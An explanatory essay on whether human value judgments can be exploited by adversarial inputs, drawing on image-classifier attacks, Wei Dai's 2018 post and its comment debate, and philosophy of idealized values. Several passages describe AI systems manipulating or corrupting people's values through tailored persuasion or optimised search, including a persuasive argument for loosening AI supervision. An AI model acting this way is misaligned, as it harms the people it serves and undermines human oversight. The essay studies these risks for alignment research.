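# Are human values immune to adversarial inputs, and would an accurate model of a person share the immunity?

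## What the question is and where it came from

An adversarial input is one that someone searches for or designs to make a judge give a wrong answer. In most research the judge is a computer program. The best-known examples are pictures with changes too faint for people to notice, which cause an image-recognition program to mislabel them. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, suggested that people have a similar weakness in their value judgments, which are their judgments of how good or bad something is. The suggestion matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because many alignment proposals rely on people's judgments or on a program that predicts them.

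### Errors that a search finds and a test misses

Adversarial inputs are often called "adversarial examples" in the technical literature, a name that comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One of the programs they studied was a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Each digit is a picture of 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The network made no errors on the pictures it had learned from and misread 1.64% of new ones. It still read every training picture correctly after the addition of random noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues also searched, picture by picture, for the smallest change that would make the network misread it. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, little more than half the size of the noise, made it misread every training picture.

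Random noise pushes some pixels towards the wrong answer and others away from it, so its effects mostly cancel, whereas an adversarial change pushes them all towards the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated the effect of such a change. Their simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "7" if the total is high enough and "3" if it is not. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the total most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. If the picture has n pixels and the weights have average absolute value m, the total rises by ε × m × n. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only about ε × m × √n, if the weights are of similar size. For a digit of 784 pixels,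 the aimed change is therefore about 28 times as strong as the random one. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is stored as about 150,000 numbers, it is nearly 390 times as strong.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a classifier that confused 3s and 7s only 1.6% of the time. With ε at 0.25, its error rate rose to 99%, though people can easily read the altered digits. The same method works on deep networks because they behave enough like a weighted sum. The attacker calculates which change to each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes the pixel slightly in that direction. Training the network uses nearly the same calculation, so the attack takes little computation. The weakness has persisted through a decade of work on defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still reports it for most networks of a standard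 image-recognition design.

Ordinary testing draws inputs at random from the kind a system will meet, so it measures average accuracy. The system's worst error can be far worse than that average suggests. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere around it, in a space of many dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no errors in 10 million random tests. By the usual statistical rule, its true error rate was very probably below one in three million. Yet the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most of its axes. The network would misclassify some points on each sphere, and anyone who knew the boundary could find them directly.

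Such errors matter more when search pressure is higher. Search pressure depends on how many candidate inputs something tries, and how cleverly it chooses them, to find one that scores highly. Suppose a judge badly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who shows it ten plans has a one in 100,000 chance of running into the flaw. A planning program that has it score ten million plans and then carries out the winner will come across about ten overrated ones, and one of these is likely to win because the judge overrates them. This is why *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats a function that is right "virtually all of the time" on natural inputs as unsafe for steering an enormous search through unnatural ones. Without such a search, a rare flaw may never come up. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image models fall for inputs that would not fool a person,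 yet may still be reliable enough for their work.

### Why alignment proposals use models of people

Search pressure enters alignment through the way designers specify an AI system's goal. Taylor et al. (2016) report that naive attempts to formalise a goal such as finding a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic usually turn out to reward behaviour that nobody intended. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that human values are, at best, "very difficult to pin down".

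The usual alternative is to let people judge, since a person can often recognise a bad plan without being able to define one. But people are too slow to judge every plan when a system considers millions. Designers therefore train a human model, which is an AI system, or part of one, that predicts what a person would judge, say or do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an approach in which people give feedback on a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the system then learns to act in ways that the model predicts people will judge favourably. Developers train chatbots with a version of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

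Other proposals try to carry over a person's reasoning as well as their verdicts. In iterated amplification, an AI system learns to imitate a person who answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and handing those to copies of the system. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person, or a model of one, picks the winner. *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), by Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a reason to be optimistic about both. They use reasoning learned from humans, so if a person has some good property, such as sound habits of weighing evidence, the larger system should have it too. Shah was less hopeful about inferring a person's values from behaviour and then optimising for them. This requires separating what people want from the systematic mistakes they make in pursuing it, which is provably impossible from behaviour alone without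 further assumptions.

An AI system that searches for plans its human model rates highly can end up with a bad one because the model mispredicted the person, who would have rejected the plan on seeing it. Image classifiers are known to fail in a similar way, by labeling images differently from the people they are supposed to match. But the model may also have predicted correctly, and the person would have approved of the bad plan. Dai wrote about this second possibility, which better prediction would not fix.

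### From classifiers to people

Dai published "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" on December 16, 2018, on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. Dai wrote that machine-learning systems tend to have trouble with adversarial examples, and more generally with inputs unlike their training data, and that there seemed to be "no reason not to expect" similar trouble in human value functions. A value function, in Dai's sense, is whatever in a person judges a situation to be good or bad.

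An AI system could cause this trouble without being hostile. It might give its users so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up and their values gave "essentially random answers". It might offer them entertainments more addictive than today's video games and social media, or answer a moral question with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Even a sincere attempt to work out what people most want could amount to the search that Szegedy and colleagues ran on their digits, if the system tried many options and kept the ones people liked best. Dai granted that some of this, such as new addictions, would happen without AI, but worried that AI would advance such technologies faster than people learned to handle them.

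The other problem the post raised was deliberate corruption, in which people use their AI systems to shift other people's values to their own advantage. Dai thought the attacker had the easier job because an attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

Dai's argument was an analogy, with no experiment to support it. In the comments, Dai defended it by describing people as a kind of machine intelligence, built partly from modules that resemble machine-learning systems and "designed" with little foresight. This makes the weakness plausible but doesn't show how closely people resemble such systems. The attack on images works because the attacker can calculate how to change each pixel, and nobody can do that calculation on a person. It can be done on a model of a person, however, and researchers have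 begun to test, for vision, whether the results carry over to people.

Dai was puzzled that nobody seemed to have publicised the parallel before. One commenter replied that people had discussed many of the same worries under other names, but not as machine-learning safety problems in humans. Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when something is trying to fool them. Shah expected quick intuitions about value to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar surroundings but was not convinced that careful reasoning would be too. Dai replied that wrong but persuasive arguments are adversarial inputs to reasoning, and that intuition and reasoning, which often check each other, can err in the same direction. Dai cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as examples of people exploiting this. Shah came to agree on balance, but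 noted that human reasoning has coped with surroundings very different from those it evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from.

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification and helped to pioneer training from human feedback, asked what the analogy added. He saw little dispute that people behave badly on some inputs, by the standards of an idealised version of themselves that they would endorse. He also agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But the details of the problem and the proposed remedies seemed to him quite different from those for security holes in machine-learning systems. The disagreement, in his view, was about how urgent the problem was compared with getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants.

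Christiano did not explain how the remedies differ, but the work on images suggests one difference. The standard defence there is adversarial training, in which the programmer generates adversarial images, labels them correctly and trains the network on them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. They could do so because a slightly altered 3 is still a 3, so they already had the correct labels. Nobody has such a label for a novel moral argument or an unfamiliar way of life, and one of Dai's commenters doubted that a person's values could be wrong about themselves at all.

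Dai answered Christiano with a stronger claim. Before drawing the parallel, Dai had thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. Afterwards, Dai thought it more likely that people behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region in the space of inputs", surrounded by a great deal of bad behaviour. Testing and patching could deal with rare bugs, but if people behave sensibly only in a small region, a powerful search, or just a fast enough change in the world, would probably carry them out of it. Dai concluded that the safety of humans deserves much less trust than it usually gets, and that the problem is harder to solve or avoid than it had seemed.

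The results on images support this only in part. Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image very close to every image they tried, so in that sense the failures are everywhere. But the digit network still worked under larger amounts of random noise, and they described the failures as "pockets" that random sampling has trouble finding. A judge like that is reliable in almost every direction, but a search will find the few in which it fails. Dai's view of people is bleaker and relies more on the other half of the analogy, that learned systems perform poorly on inputs far from anything in their training.

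The exchange leaves two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether adversarial inputs exist for people's value judgments. The second is whether a model that predicts a person accurately would share whatever resistance the person has. It might not, since a network can be right on ten million ordinary cases and still make errors on other inputs that the person wouldn't make. Or the model might be accurate enough to reproduce the person's weaknesses as well as their strengths.

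Another commenter on Dai's post answered both questions with a dilemma. If some inputs corrupt human values and nobody can ever identify them, the problem is hopeless, because solving it would require identifying them. If people can instead identify the situations that would mislead part of their values, as with addictive social media, then their complete values never go wrong, and an AI that models people accurately would have the same immunity.

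## What it means for a value judgment to be wrong

The dilemma assumes that values can go wrong, which another of Dai's commenters, cyberbyte, doubted. Cyberbyte argued that a person's values, unlike a picture, have no true label to be checked against, because they are what an aligned AI system is supposed to match. Values might fail to match an objective morality, if there is one, but cyberbyte thought designers should then aim at that morality and disregard anyone's values. The commenter granted that values can conflict and change, and that an AI's imperfect copy of them might have adversarial inputs, but saw these as different problems.

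Dai replied that outside the small range of situations where people behave sensibly, their values are probably random, and that it seemed wrong to treat random judgments as a person's real values and maximise them. cyberbyte disagreed, arguing that whatever people value for its own sake is arbitrary in one sense, since no further reason supports it. cyberbyte added that someone comparing two alien situations would probably be indifferent between them, and that an argument that made them prefer one would change their beliefs, not their values.

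Dai conceded that values might apply to a person's mental picture of a situation, so that a person who can't picture a sufficiently alien situation reaches no verdict about it. But the process that forms the picture then has the same weakness. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities might be adversarial inputs to the part of the brain that estimates how much good an action does. Dai also thought that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A value someone learned as a child seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain, and random verdicts about alien situations seem more like the second kind.

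Philosophers have had much the same argument about what is good for a person. Many hold that it depends on the person's desires, but they usually mean the desires the person would have with better information. David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies using these better-informed desires instead of the actual ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's analogy with a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would correct nothing. Sobel answers that people can have the wrong idea of the thing they want. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream they like best will cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. Careful tasting is a better guide to the best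 flavour for them than careless tasting, even though the answer depends entirely on their own liking.

This answers much of cyberbyte's objection. A person's verdict can be wrong even without any truth outside that person, provided they would judge differently under conditions that deserve more trust. The main difficulty is specifying those conditions.

### A definition that names its standard

Let V(x) be the score a judge V gives an input x, and let S(x) be the score x gets from a standard S, such as the judge's own verdict after careful reflection. Then x is adversarial for V, relative to S, if a search selected x because V(x) is high while S(x) is low.

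When both scores use the same scale, the judge's score V(x) equals the standard's score S(x) plus an error. Suppose V and S are both 7 for one plan, while for a second plan S is 2 and V is 8, an error of 6. A search that keeps the plan with the higher V will keep the second, although it is five points worse by the standard.

If the standard S is the person's present verdict V, the error is zero for every input, so no input can be adversarial. This is the situation cyberbyte described. For any other S, it is an open question whether any input can be adversarial, and the answer may differ from one S to the next. A claim that human values are immune is therefore not very informative without a stated standard.

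### Earlier selves and higher-order desires

The simplest standard is the values the person held before the input arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears that he will lose his ideals once he has it. He tells his wife that if that happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. This standard would protect him from being corrupted by the money, but it would also stop him from ever finding out that he had been mistaken. Dai saw the same problem. People who think they need no further moral development can have their AI systems block any message that might change their values, but Dai was less sure of having the right values and so could not do this.

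The earlier self may also be unable to judge. On Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it love it but cannot explain it to a human. Paul calls such an experience transformative because nobody can know what it will be like without having it, and because it changes what they most want. The human and the vampire may assess the choice differently, and Paul asks which assessment should count. Paul considers having a first child a real choice of this kind. Other philosophers reply that experiences such as looking after a much younger sibling give a fair idea of what parenthood is like.

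Richard Pettigrew would count both assessments by taking a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people, and that there may be no common scale on which to compare them. Pettigrew's method has another drawback when someone is searching for inputs, because an input that creates a contented future self scores higher due to that self's approval.

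Harry Frankfurt's work on free will suggests a standard that can be applied at a single moment in a person's life. People have desires about their desires, and a craving can be wrong because it conflicts with these. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but wants not to act on that desire. Pomona College course notes quote a passage in which Frankfurt says such an addict may call the craving "a force other than his own". Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who wants to want the drug and would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if it faded, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. By the standard of higher-order desires, nothing is wrong with the willing addict.

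It is also not obvious why higher-order desires should win. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers someone who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes not to want this. Both are desires, so giving the second more authority requires a further argument. If the second does overrule the first, a third-order desire might overrule the second, and so on without end. One of Frankfurt's answers, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, was that the checking can stop when people are satisfied with their motives and feel no restlessness or resistance. However, a powerful enough drug could also produce that satisfaction.

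### What a better-informed self would want

Many philosophers instead judge a person's good by what the person would want with full information. Sobel lists Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among those who have developed or endorsed this view, and Michael Smith among those with a comparable view of reasons for action. A LessWrong article that crazy88 co-wrote explains the appeal with the example of a person who wants to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A comment on the article notes that a model that only predicted the person's choice would predict drinking. But the person values water and would refuse the glass if they knew it held bleach.

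Railton's version is based on what the informed self would want the actual person to want. The difference matters because the two have different needs. Someone going to the cinema has to look up the film times, while their informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. The informed self therefore acts as an adviser, and the philosopher Connie Rosati named these views "ideal advisor" theories.

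Crazy88 and the co-author summarise four objections to such advisers that Sobel raised in 1994, well before defending the use of informed desires. First, an informed self's outlook changes over time, so a person has many advisers, and they may disagree. Second, the adviser may have to live some lives in order to judge them, and living one may make it impossible to live another without bias. Third, having the adviser live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end might drive it mad, and remembering a life can be very unlike living it. Fourth, an adviser used to its own far better state might see the actual person's life much as people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

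Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The first is that people may not care what their adviser wants. Someone without empathy can ignore the wishes of an empathetic adviser, just as someone who hates chocolate can ignore an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Rosati also doubted that the idea of the adviser is coherent. To appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin was not persuaded that such a being is impossible, and suggested that Rosati might accept a more modest adviser, who knows only what the person is capable of knowing.

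A modest adviser also avoids a problem Carlsmith raises about advisers with full information, which no human brain could hold. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It urges him to create a world of light bouncing between tiny machines instead of a world of happy puppies, for reasons he cannot understand. He has no way to tell whether it sees something precious or has gone badly wrong. There may also be many such advisers, because the order in which someone reads books or has experiences can affect the values they end up with.

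These objections are most serious for a theory that has to define a person's good in every case. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, an AI system that only needs a reasonably accurate idea of what someone values can tolerate more imperfection. They propose simulating many versions of a person, who developed in different ways, and letting them vote and bargain. This avoids three of Sobel's objections, though perhaps not the one about being better off dead. A simpler test is often enough for spotting adversarial inputs, namely what the person would conclude with accurate information they can take in, enough time, and nobody pressing them. This test catches the bleach case and most fraud, but it helps much less when the information itself changes the person.

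### Moral truth, or no truth at all

Anyone who believes in objective moral truth can judge a value judgment wrong when it conflicts with that truth. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) compares this standard with two others: people's actual preferences, and the preferences they would have if they were better informed and more rational. Actual preferences are the easiest to measure, but they include those of sadists. Moral truth avoids this problem, but nobody knows how to measure it.

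People may not even be able to estimate which values are right. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has good reason to hold it. Evolution may have acted like the pill by giving people values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. The most sweeping version of this argument implies that nobody can make even a reasonable guess at the right values. Dale and Saad think arguments that sweeping are probably the least plausible of their kind. Narrower ones, such as those targeting retribution or favouritism towards humans, are harder to dismiss. If they succeed, whole populations have been making wrong value judgments with no adversary involved.

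Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, thinks the search for people's true values is a mistake. People are physical systems, and describing one as having preferences means choosing a model of that person and their surroundings. Even if we knew the exact state of someone's brain, several models could fit it and the person's behaviour while implying different preferences. Steiner sees no need to treat these models as competing guesses at a single truth. The usual worry about an AI system that optimises a close copy of human values is that it will push the world into states where the copy and the true values disagree. On Steiner's view, the disagreement is between different models of the same person.

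Steiner thinks an AI system should learn how people want others to interpret them and choose its models of them accordingly. Steiner admits that this is circular, because the system needs a model to learn those preferences, but accepts the circularity. Under a slightly changed definition, an input is adversarial if one model rates it highly and the other acceptable models rate it low. In states where the acceptable models disagree widely with one another, Steiner thinks the notion of human preference no longer applies, and an AI system should keep the world away from such states. One commenter objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies.

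Steiner's view seems right about alien situations, and Dai's remark about random verdicts suggests the same. The view matters less in ordinary situations. For example, any reasonable model of the person holding the glass of bleach will imply that they do not want to drink it.

### Misjudgment and value change

Suppose a person loves their children and their work, and a dealer tries to sell them a drug that makes people want only the drug. The dealer describes it as a relaxing weekend, and the person rates the offer highly. This is a misjudgment, because they rated the offer wrongly while their values stayed the same. The adversarial input is the sales talk, V is the person's verdict on the dealer's description, and S is their verdict on an accurate description, which would be enough to put them off.

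Now suppose the person takes the drug. It causes a value change, meaning it alters what they care about and therefore how they judge things later. They now rank the next dose above their children, and they may do so without making any factual mistake. Telling them what the drug does no longer helps, because they already know and approve. Misjudgment and value change need different defences, and either can occur without the other. Someone who is forced to take the drug undergoes a value change without misjudging anything. Buying a worthless imitation is a misjudgment, but it leaves the buyer's values unchanged.

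Once the person has taken the drug, the standards give different answers. Their earlier self still condemns the drug, but their higher-order desires do not, because someone who wants only the drug does not want to be rid of the craving. In Frankfurt's terms, the person is now either a willing addict or a wanton, someone with no preference about which of their desires prevails. The fully informed adviser also becomes unreliable if it has to take the drug to know what that life is like, because it will then want only the drug and recommend it. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty with a machine that produces bliss. Its users regularly come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, and it is unclear whether they have become addicts or have learned how good the experience is.

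The results of an AI system that searches for things people like therefore depend heavily on when it asks them. If it scores each option by how people rate it afterwards, the drug will score near the top, and the more completely it takes over its users, the higher it will score. If it goes by what well-informed people say beforehand, the drug will score near the bottom, but so might parenthood, for some people who would have been very glad of it. Still, approval afterwards is weak evidence because, as Carlsmith observes, the process that changes someone can also cause them to approve of the change. Brainwashing that turned someone into a paperclip maximiser could also convince them that it had improved their judgment.

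### Telling corruption from moral growth

Many value changes are welcome. Someone who grew up despising foreigners may come to respect them after living among them, and the fact that their earlier self would have disapproved is no reason to call the change corruption. Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, have tried to distinguish influences that undermine it from those that don't. Brainwashing and addiction are their standard examples of the first kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the general distinction "extremely elusive".

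One workable way to test a change in values is by how it came about and what it left intact. Everyone gets values from family and culture, so autonomy cannot require people to be the source of their own values. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, it requires only the capacity to assess them critically. A change looks like growth if it gave the person something to assess, such as an argument or an acquaintance with other people's lives, and if they can still assess the new value afterwards and drop it for good reason. Respect for foreigners meets both conditions, but the drug meets neither, because it gives the person nothing to assess and leaves them with no other concern from which to object.

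Carlsmith also discusses checking whether the same process would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything is a poor reason to believe what it did convince them of. But people also grow attached to whichever town they were born in, and few would call that corruption. And some corrupting messages might pass the check because they work only because of what they say.

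A skilled manipulator could get past the main test as well. *Freedom and Indoctrination* (Garnett, 2015) discusses an argument about people who are radically manipulated yet meet the usual conditions for acting freely. They know the relevant facts, respond to reasons, endorse their own desires and are not coerced. Finding anything wrong with them requires looking beyond their present state of mind to who shaped it and why. That history helps when there is a manipulator, but an AI system searching for things people like could produce the same result without any bad intent.

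The test gives no answer when a person's earlier and later selves both reason well and still disagree. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing a falsehood or an error of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel is dismayed at the prospect, but after reading it would find its vision of life more compelling. Both selves can explain their views, and neither has lost the capacity to reflect. An AI system deciding whether to recommend the book could ask the altruist, but explaining the choice properly might require explaining the book's ideas, which might be enough to convert the altruist. Dai expected this to be a general problem. A system that could not ask for guidance without risking corrupting its user might be too cautious to act, or might corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

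## The dilemma and whether each half holds

The dilemma comes from a short comment under Dai's post. The commenter thinks that either there is "no hope of solving this problem", or people are immune because their "true, complete values" never misbehave.

### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Either people can identify inputs that corrupt human values, or they cannot.
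2. If they cannot, the fear of such inputs has no example behind it.
3. If they can, they have recognised those inputs as bad, so they have some defence against them.
4. An accurate human model would share that defence.

If all four premises are true, either the fear is unfounded or better prediction resolves it. Designers would then only need to make their models of people more accurate.

Premise 2 differs from the original comment, which called the problem hopeless. A hopeless problem can still be real, so human values could still be badly vulnerable under the commenter's version. Concluding that people are safe requires the claim that the fear is unfounded.

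"Hopeless" is also too strong. Someone who knows that a few mushrooms in a wood are deadly, but not which ones, can still decline to eat any. Designers who expect a powerful search to turn up corrupting inputs could likewise limit the search without knowing which ones it would find. People may also learn to identify inputs they can't identify now. Dai suggested using philosophical reasoning to work out whether there is a right way to extend values from familiar situations to alien ones.

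The best support for premise 3 is that calling an input corrupting is itself a value judgment. A person who objects to social media because it is addictive is relying on human values. Every example a critic offers is therefore a case in which somebody used their values to reach the right answer. The user craves more scrolling but also wants to sleep and to see their friends, and when they weigh everything together they condemn the scrolling, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict condemns the drug.

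Cyberbyte, the commenter who doubted that values can be wrong, made a separate argument that supports premise 4. An AI aligned with Dai would share Dai's view that corrupting people is wrong, so it would not do so on purpose. Dai had also thought of the danger of corrupting people by accident, so a much more intelligent AI should think of it too and try hard to avoid it. Cyberbyte admitted that this reasoning sounded "a bit naive" but wasn't sure it was wrong.

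The support for premise 3 has a flaw. Nobody can cite an example that nobody has recognised, so people's values will look good on known examples whether or not they are good in general. Similarly, a bank's list of known frauds contains only those the bank caught, so it doesn't show how many the bank missed.

### When nobody can name an example

Failing to find something is strong evidence against it only if a search would probably have found it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that powerful corrupting inputs exist. If such inputs would have had a 90% chance of being noticed by now, the lack of a known example should lower the probability that they exist to about 9%. If they would have had only a 10% chance of being noticed, the probability should fall only to about 47%.

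One reason to think the chance is low is that a successful input leaves the person satisfied with their judgment. A fooled image classifier can give a nonsense answer with "utmost confidence", as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes. A person whose value judgment had gone wrong in a similar way would feel no doubt and, if asked, would say they had chosen well.

An adversarial input may also look harmless. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Adam Gleave discussed experiments with AI agents that learn to play against each other at games such as sumo wrestling. He trained agents to beat one particular opponent, rather than to play well against anyone, and found that this was often fairly easy. The winning agent's behaviour could look silly but exploit a bug in the opponent. Someone who had watched that opponent's ordinary matches would have had little reason to consider such behaviour dangerous.

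A defender can answer that people have been searching for one another's weaknesses for thousands of years. Sellers, preachers and rulers stood to gain a lot from a message that would convert anyone. The converts might not have noticed anything wrong, but their families and the preacher's rivals would have. This is good evidence that there is no simple message that works on nearly everyone and that people could find by trial and error. It is much weaker evidence against inputs that must be tailored to one person or found by testing millions of candidates.

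The critic can also go too far by defining a corrupting input as one that no victim, bystander or later investigator could ever detect. The lack of examples is then no evidence against such inputs, but nothing could be evidence for them either. Belief in them might itself be the result of one, and it gives no guidance about which books or conversations to avoid, so this fear doesn't deserve much weight.

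A more reasonable critic would say only that victims usually fail to recognise the adversarial input at the time. Other people could still find indirect evidence of it. For example, researchers could randomly divide similar people into two groups and ask both whether it would be good for humanity to live entirely in simulations. One group would read a text optimised to make them say yes, and the other a text optimised to make them say no. Suppose nearly everyone in each group came away convinced. If the question has a single answer for people who started out alike, at least one of the texts must have misled its readers, and the researchers could conclude this without knowing which one.

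Researchers could also vary the strength of the search on questions whose answers they already know. If people's errors kept increasing as the search grew stronger, that would be a reason to fear searches stronger than any yet run. If the errors levelled off at a low rate, there would be much less reason for that fear.

Some indirect evidence of this kind already exists. People who leave cults often say afterwards that they had not been thinking clearly, so a victim can fail to recognise an adversarial input for years and it can still be discovered later. There is also evidence from perception. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, reported that adversarial images made for image models also affect the human brain. That makes it more plausible that people share some weaknesses with trained networks, though misperceiving a picture is very different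 from having one's values corrupted.

### A book written to convince its reader

One contributor to an online debate about AI safety imagined a genie who hands someone a 30,000-word book, perfectly optimised to convince that reader that it contains the true solution to alignment. The contributor asked whether the book would really contain it. In a harsher version, the genie first picks a false claim and then writes whatever will make the reader believe it.

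A careful reader's conviction is normally evidence that a book is right, because good books convince such a reader more often than bad ones do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 ordinary books claim to solve a problem and 50 of them do. The reader is convinced by 40 of the 50 good books and 95 of the 950 bad ones. A book that convinces this reader then has a 40 in 135 chance of being right, or about 30%, compared with 5% for a book picked at random. The genie's books convince the reader every time, so the reader's conviction is no longer evidence that a book is right. If the genie began with a false claim, the reader is just as sure even though the chance that the book is right is zero.

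The story also shows that "identify" has more than one meaning in the dilemma. People can describe the genie's book and know that they should distrust it, so the fear is based on an example of a sort. But they can't quote a line of the book or pick it out on a shelf. If someone slipped it in among the 1,000 ordinary books without mentioning the genie, the reader would finish it convinced, because being able to describe a danger gives little protection to someone who can't recognize it.

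The genie story is no evidence that people are vulnerable, because the possibility of such a book is one of the story's premises. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>120,000</sup> possible sequences of 30,000 words, but that doesn't guarantee that any of them would work. Presumably no book could convince a healthy reader that they have three arms, but readers can check that claim by counting. They have no such quick check on a claim about which distant future would be best, so a false claim of that kind should be easier to convince them of.

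Another reply is that a reader could lose every argument to the genie and still refuse to do anything monstrous. Dai once described moral and philosophical reflection as a safety mechanism built into people. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it felt the opposite, that reflection is unsafe and low-level instincts are the safety check. A person may hold a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

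This is a real defence, but it protects people only from conclusions that feel repugnant. A book that argued for a dull change to the rules for supervising an AI system would not provoke that reaction. Rohin Shah, unlike cousin_it, trusted explicit reasoning more than quick intuition. A cautious reader could act only when reasoning and intuition agreed, which would leave the genie with fewer options. Dai thought such checks might often stop manipulation by other people but would probably not withstand "heavier optimization power".

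The reader's safest course is not to open the book.

### Recognising a danger and withstanding it

Turning the book down is avoidance, which means staying away from an input one expects to be harmful. Resistance under exposure is different, because it means judging and acting well after receiving the input. A person who judges the book correctly when declining it would judge it wrongly after reading it. Premise 3 is therefore true of the genie's book only for readers who have been warned and can still refuse.

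The LessWrong post *GTFO Social Media Before You Can't* describes a plan based on this difference. The writer expects social media to become too addictive to quit, and so wants to quit while that is still possible. The preparations include downloading whole YouTube channels and setting up automatic downloads from favourite creators.

Recognition can also come too late to help. Sohl-Dickstein described sometimes scrolling through Twitter for two hours and then thinking, "what did I just do?", so knowing about the problem had evidently not kept it from recurring.

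The defender can reply that avoidance is a good defence. Nobody can safely drink a glass of bleach, but people stay safe by reading the label, and no one thinks this vulnerability makes their values defective. The original comment claimed only that a person's complete values never misbehave, and someone who deletes an app because they know they would get hooked on it has values that are working well. The contributor who imagined the genie argued similarly that people's values have flaws, but that people manage because they do not seek out whatever would exploit those flaws most. They know that they are fallible and try to avoid situations that would make them act against their better judgment.

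This is convincing when the danger is labelled and people can refuse it without giving up much, but many inputs come mixed with things people need. Dai considered cutting off all outside contact as a defence against manipulation. This would have to include contact with other people, since they might be passing on messages from somebody's AI. But it would badly damage a person's moral development, which depends partly on hearing from others.

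People often learn to label something as dangerous because it has already harmed others, which works as long as the harm reaches a few people well before it reaches everyone. One commenter on Dai's post gave "almost all people spending lives in an addictive VR" as an easily imaginable catastrophe, and so doubted that the problem was neglected. In such a world, few people would be left outside to warn others. The defender can fairly reply that the commenter gave a warning before there were any victims, and early warnings do help. But a warning protects people only if they act on it before the technology becomes hard to give up, and until then most users may see nothing wrong with it.

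### New dangers and borrowed defences

Until recently, the strongest optimisers trying to exploit human judgment were other humans, so how well it has resisted them is a poor guide to how it would do against something much stronger. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* discusses the engineering version of this problem. Someone who builds a system for an environment that contains much more powerful optimisers has to make it useful and then spend a lot of extra time making it secure, or the optimisers can exploit it for their own goals.

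But many human defences are general. Someone who has never heard of a particular drug can still refuse a stranger's pills, and a habit of waiting a week before any large decision protects against dangers that nobody has described yet. Shah also pointed out to Dai that human reasoning has coped with surroundings very unlike those it evolved in.

General caution depends on noticing warning signs, however, and a search can select for inputs that have none. Suppose a planning system generates 100,000 attractive but harmful plans, and a cautious person would reject 99% of them. If the system discards those, 1,000 harmful plans remain, all of which the person would accept. The person's caution still helps if the system then picks a plan at random. If 99,000 good plans also remain, the chance of picking a harmful one is only 1%. But if the system picks the plan the person rates highest, the risk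 could be far greater, because some of the harmful plans may have survived by being overrated.

The premise that "people can identify the danger" is true if a few experts can, but everyone else is protected only if the warning reaches them and they believe it. Much of what keeps a person safe comes from outside them in this way, from laws, doctors, or friends who notice that they have changed. These outside defences work best when many people meet the same input and can compare their experiences. The agents that Gleave described on AXRP had learned to beat one specific opponent. An AI system that similarly tailored its messages to each person would make comparison harder, because no two people would have received the same messages.

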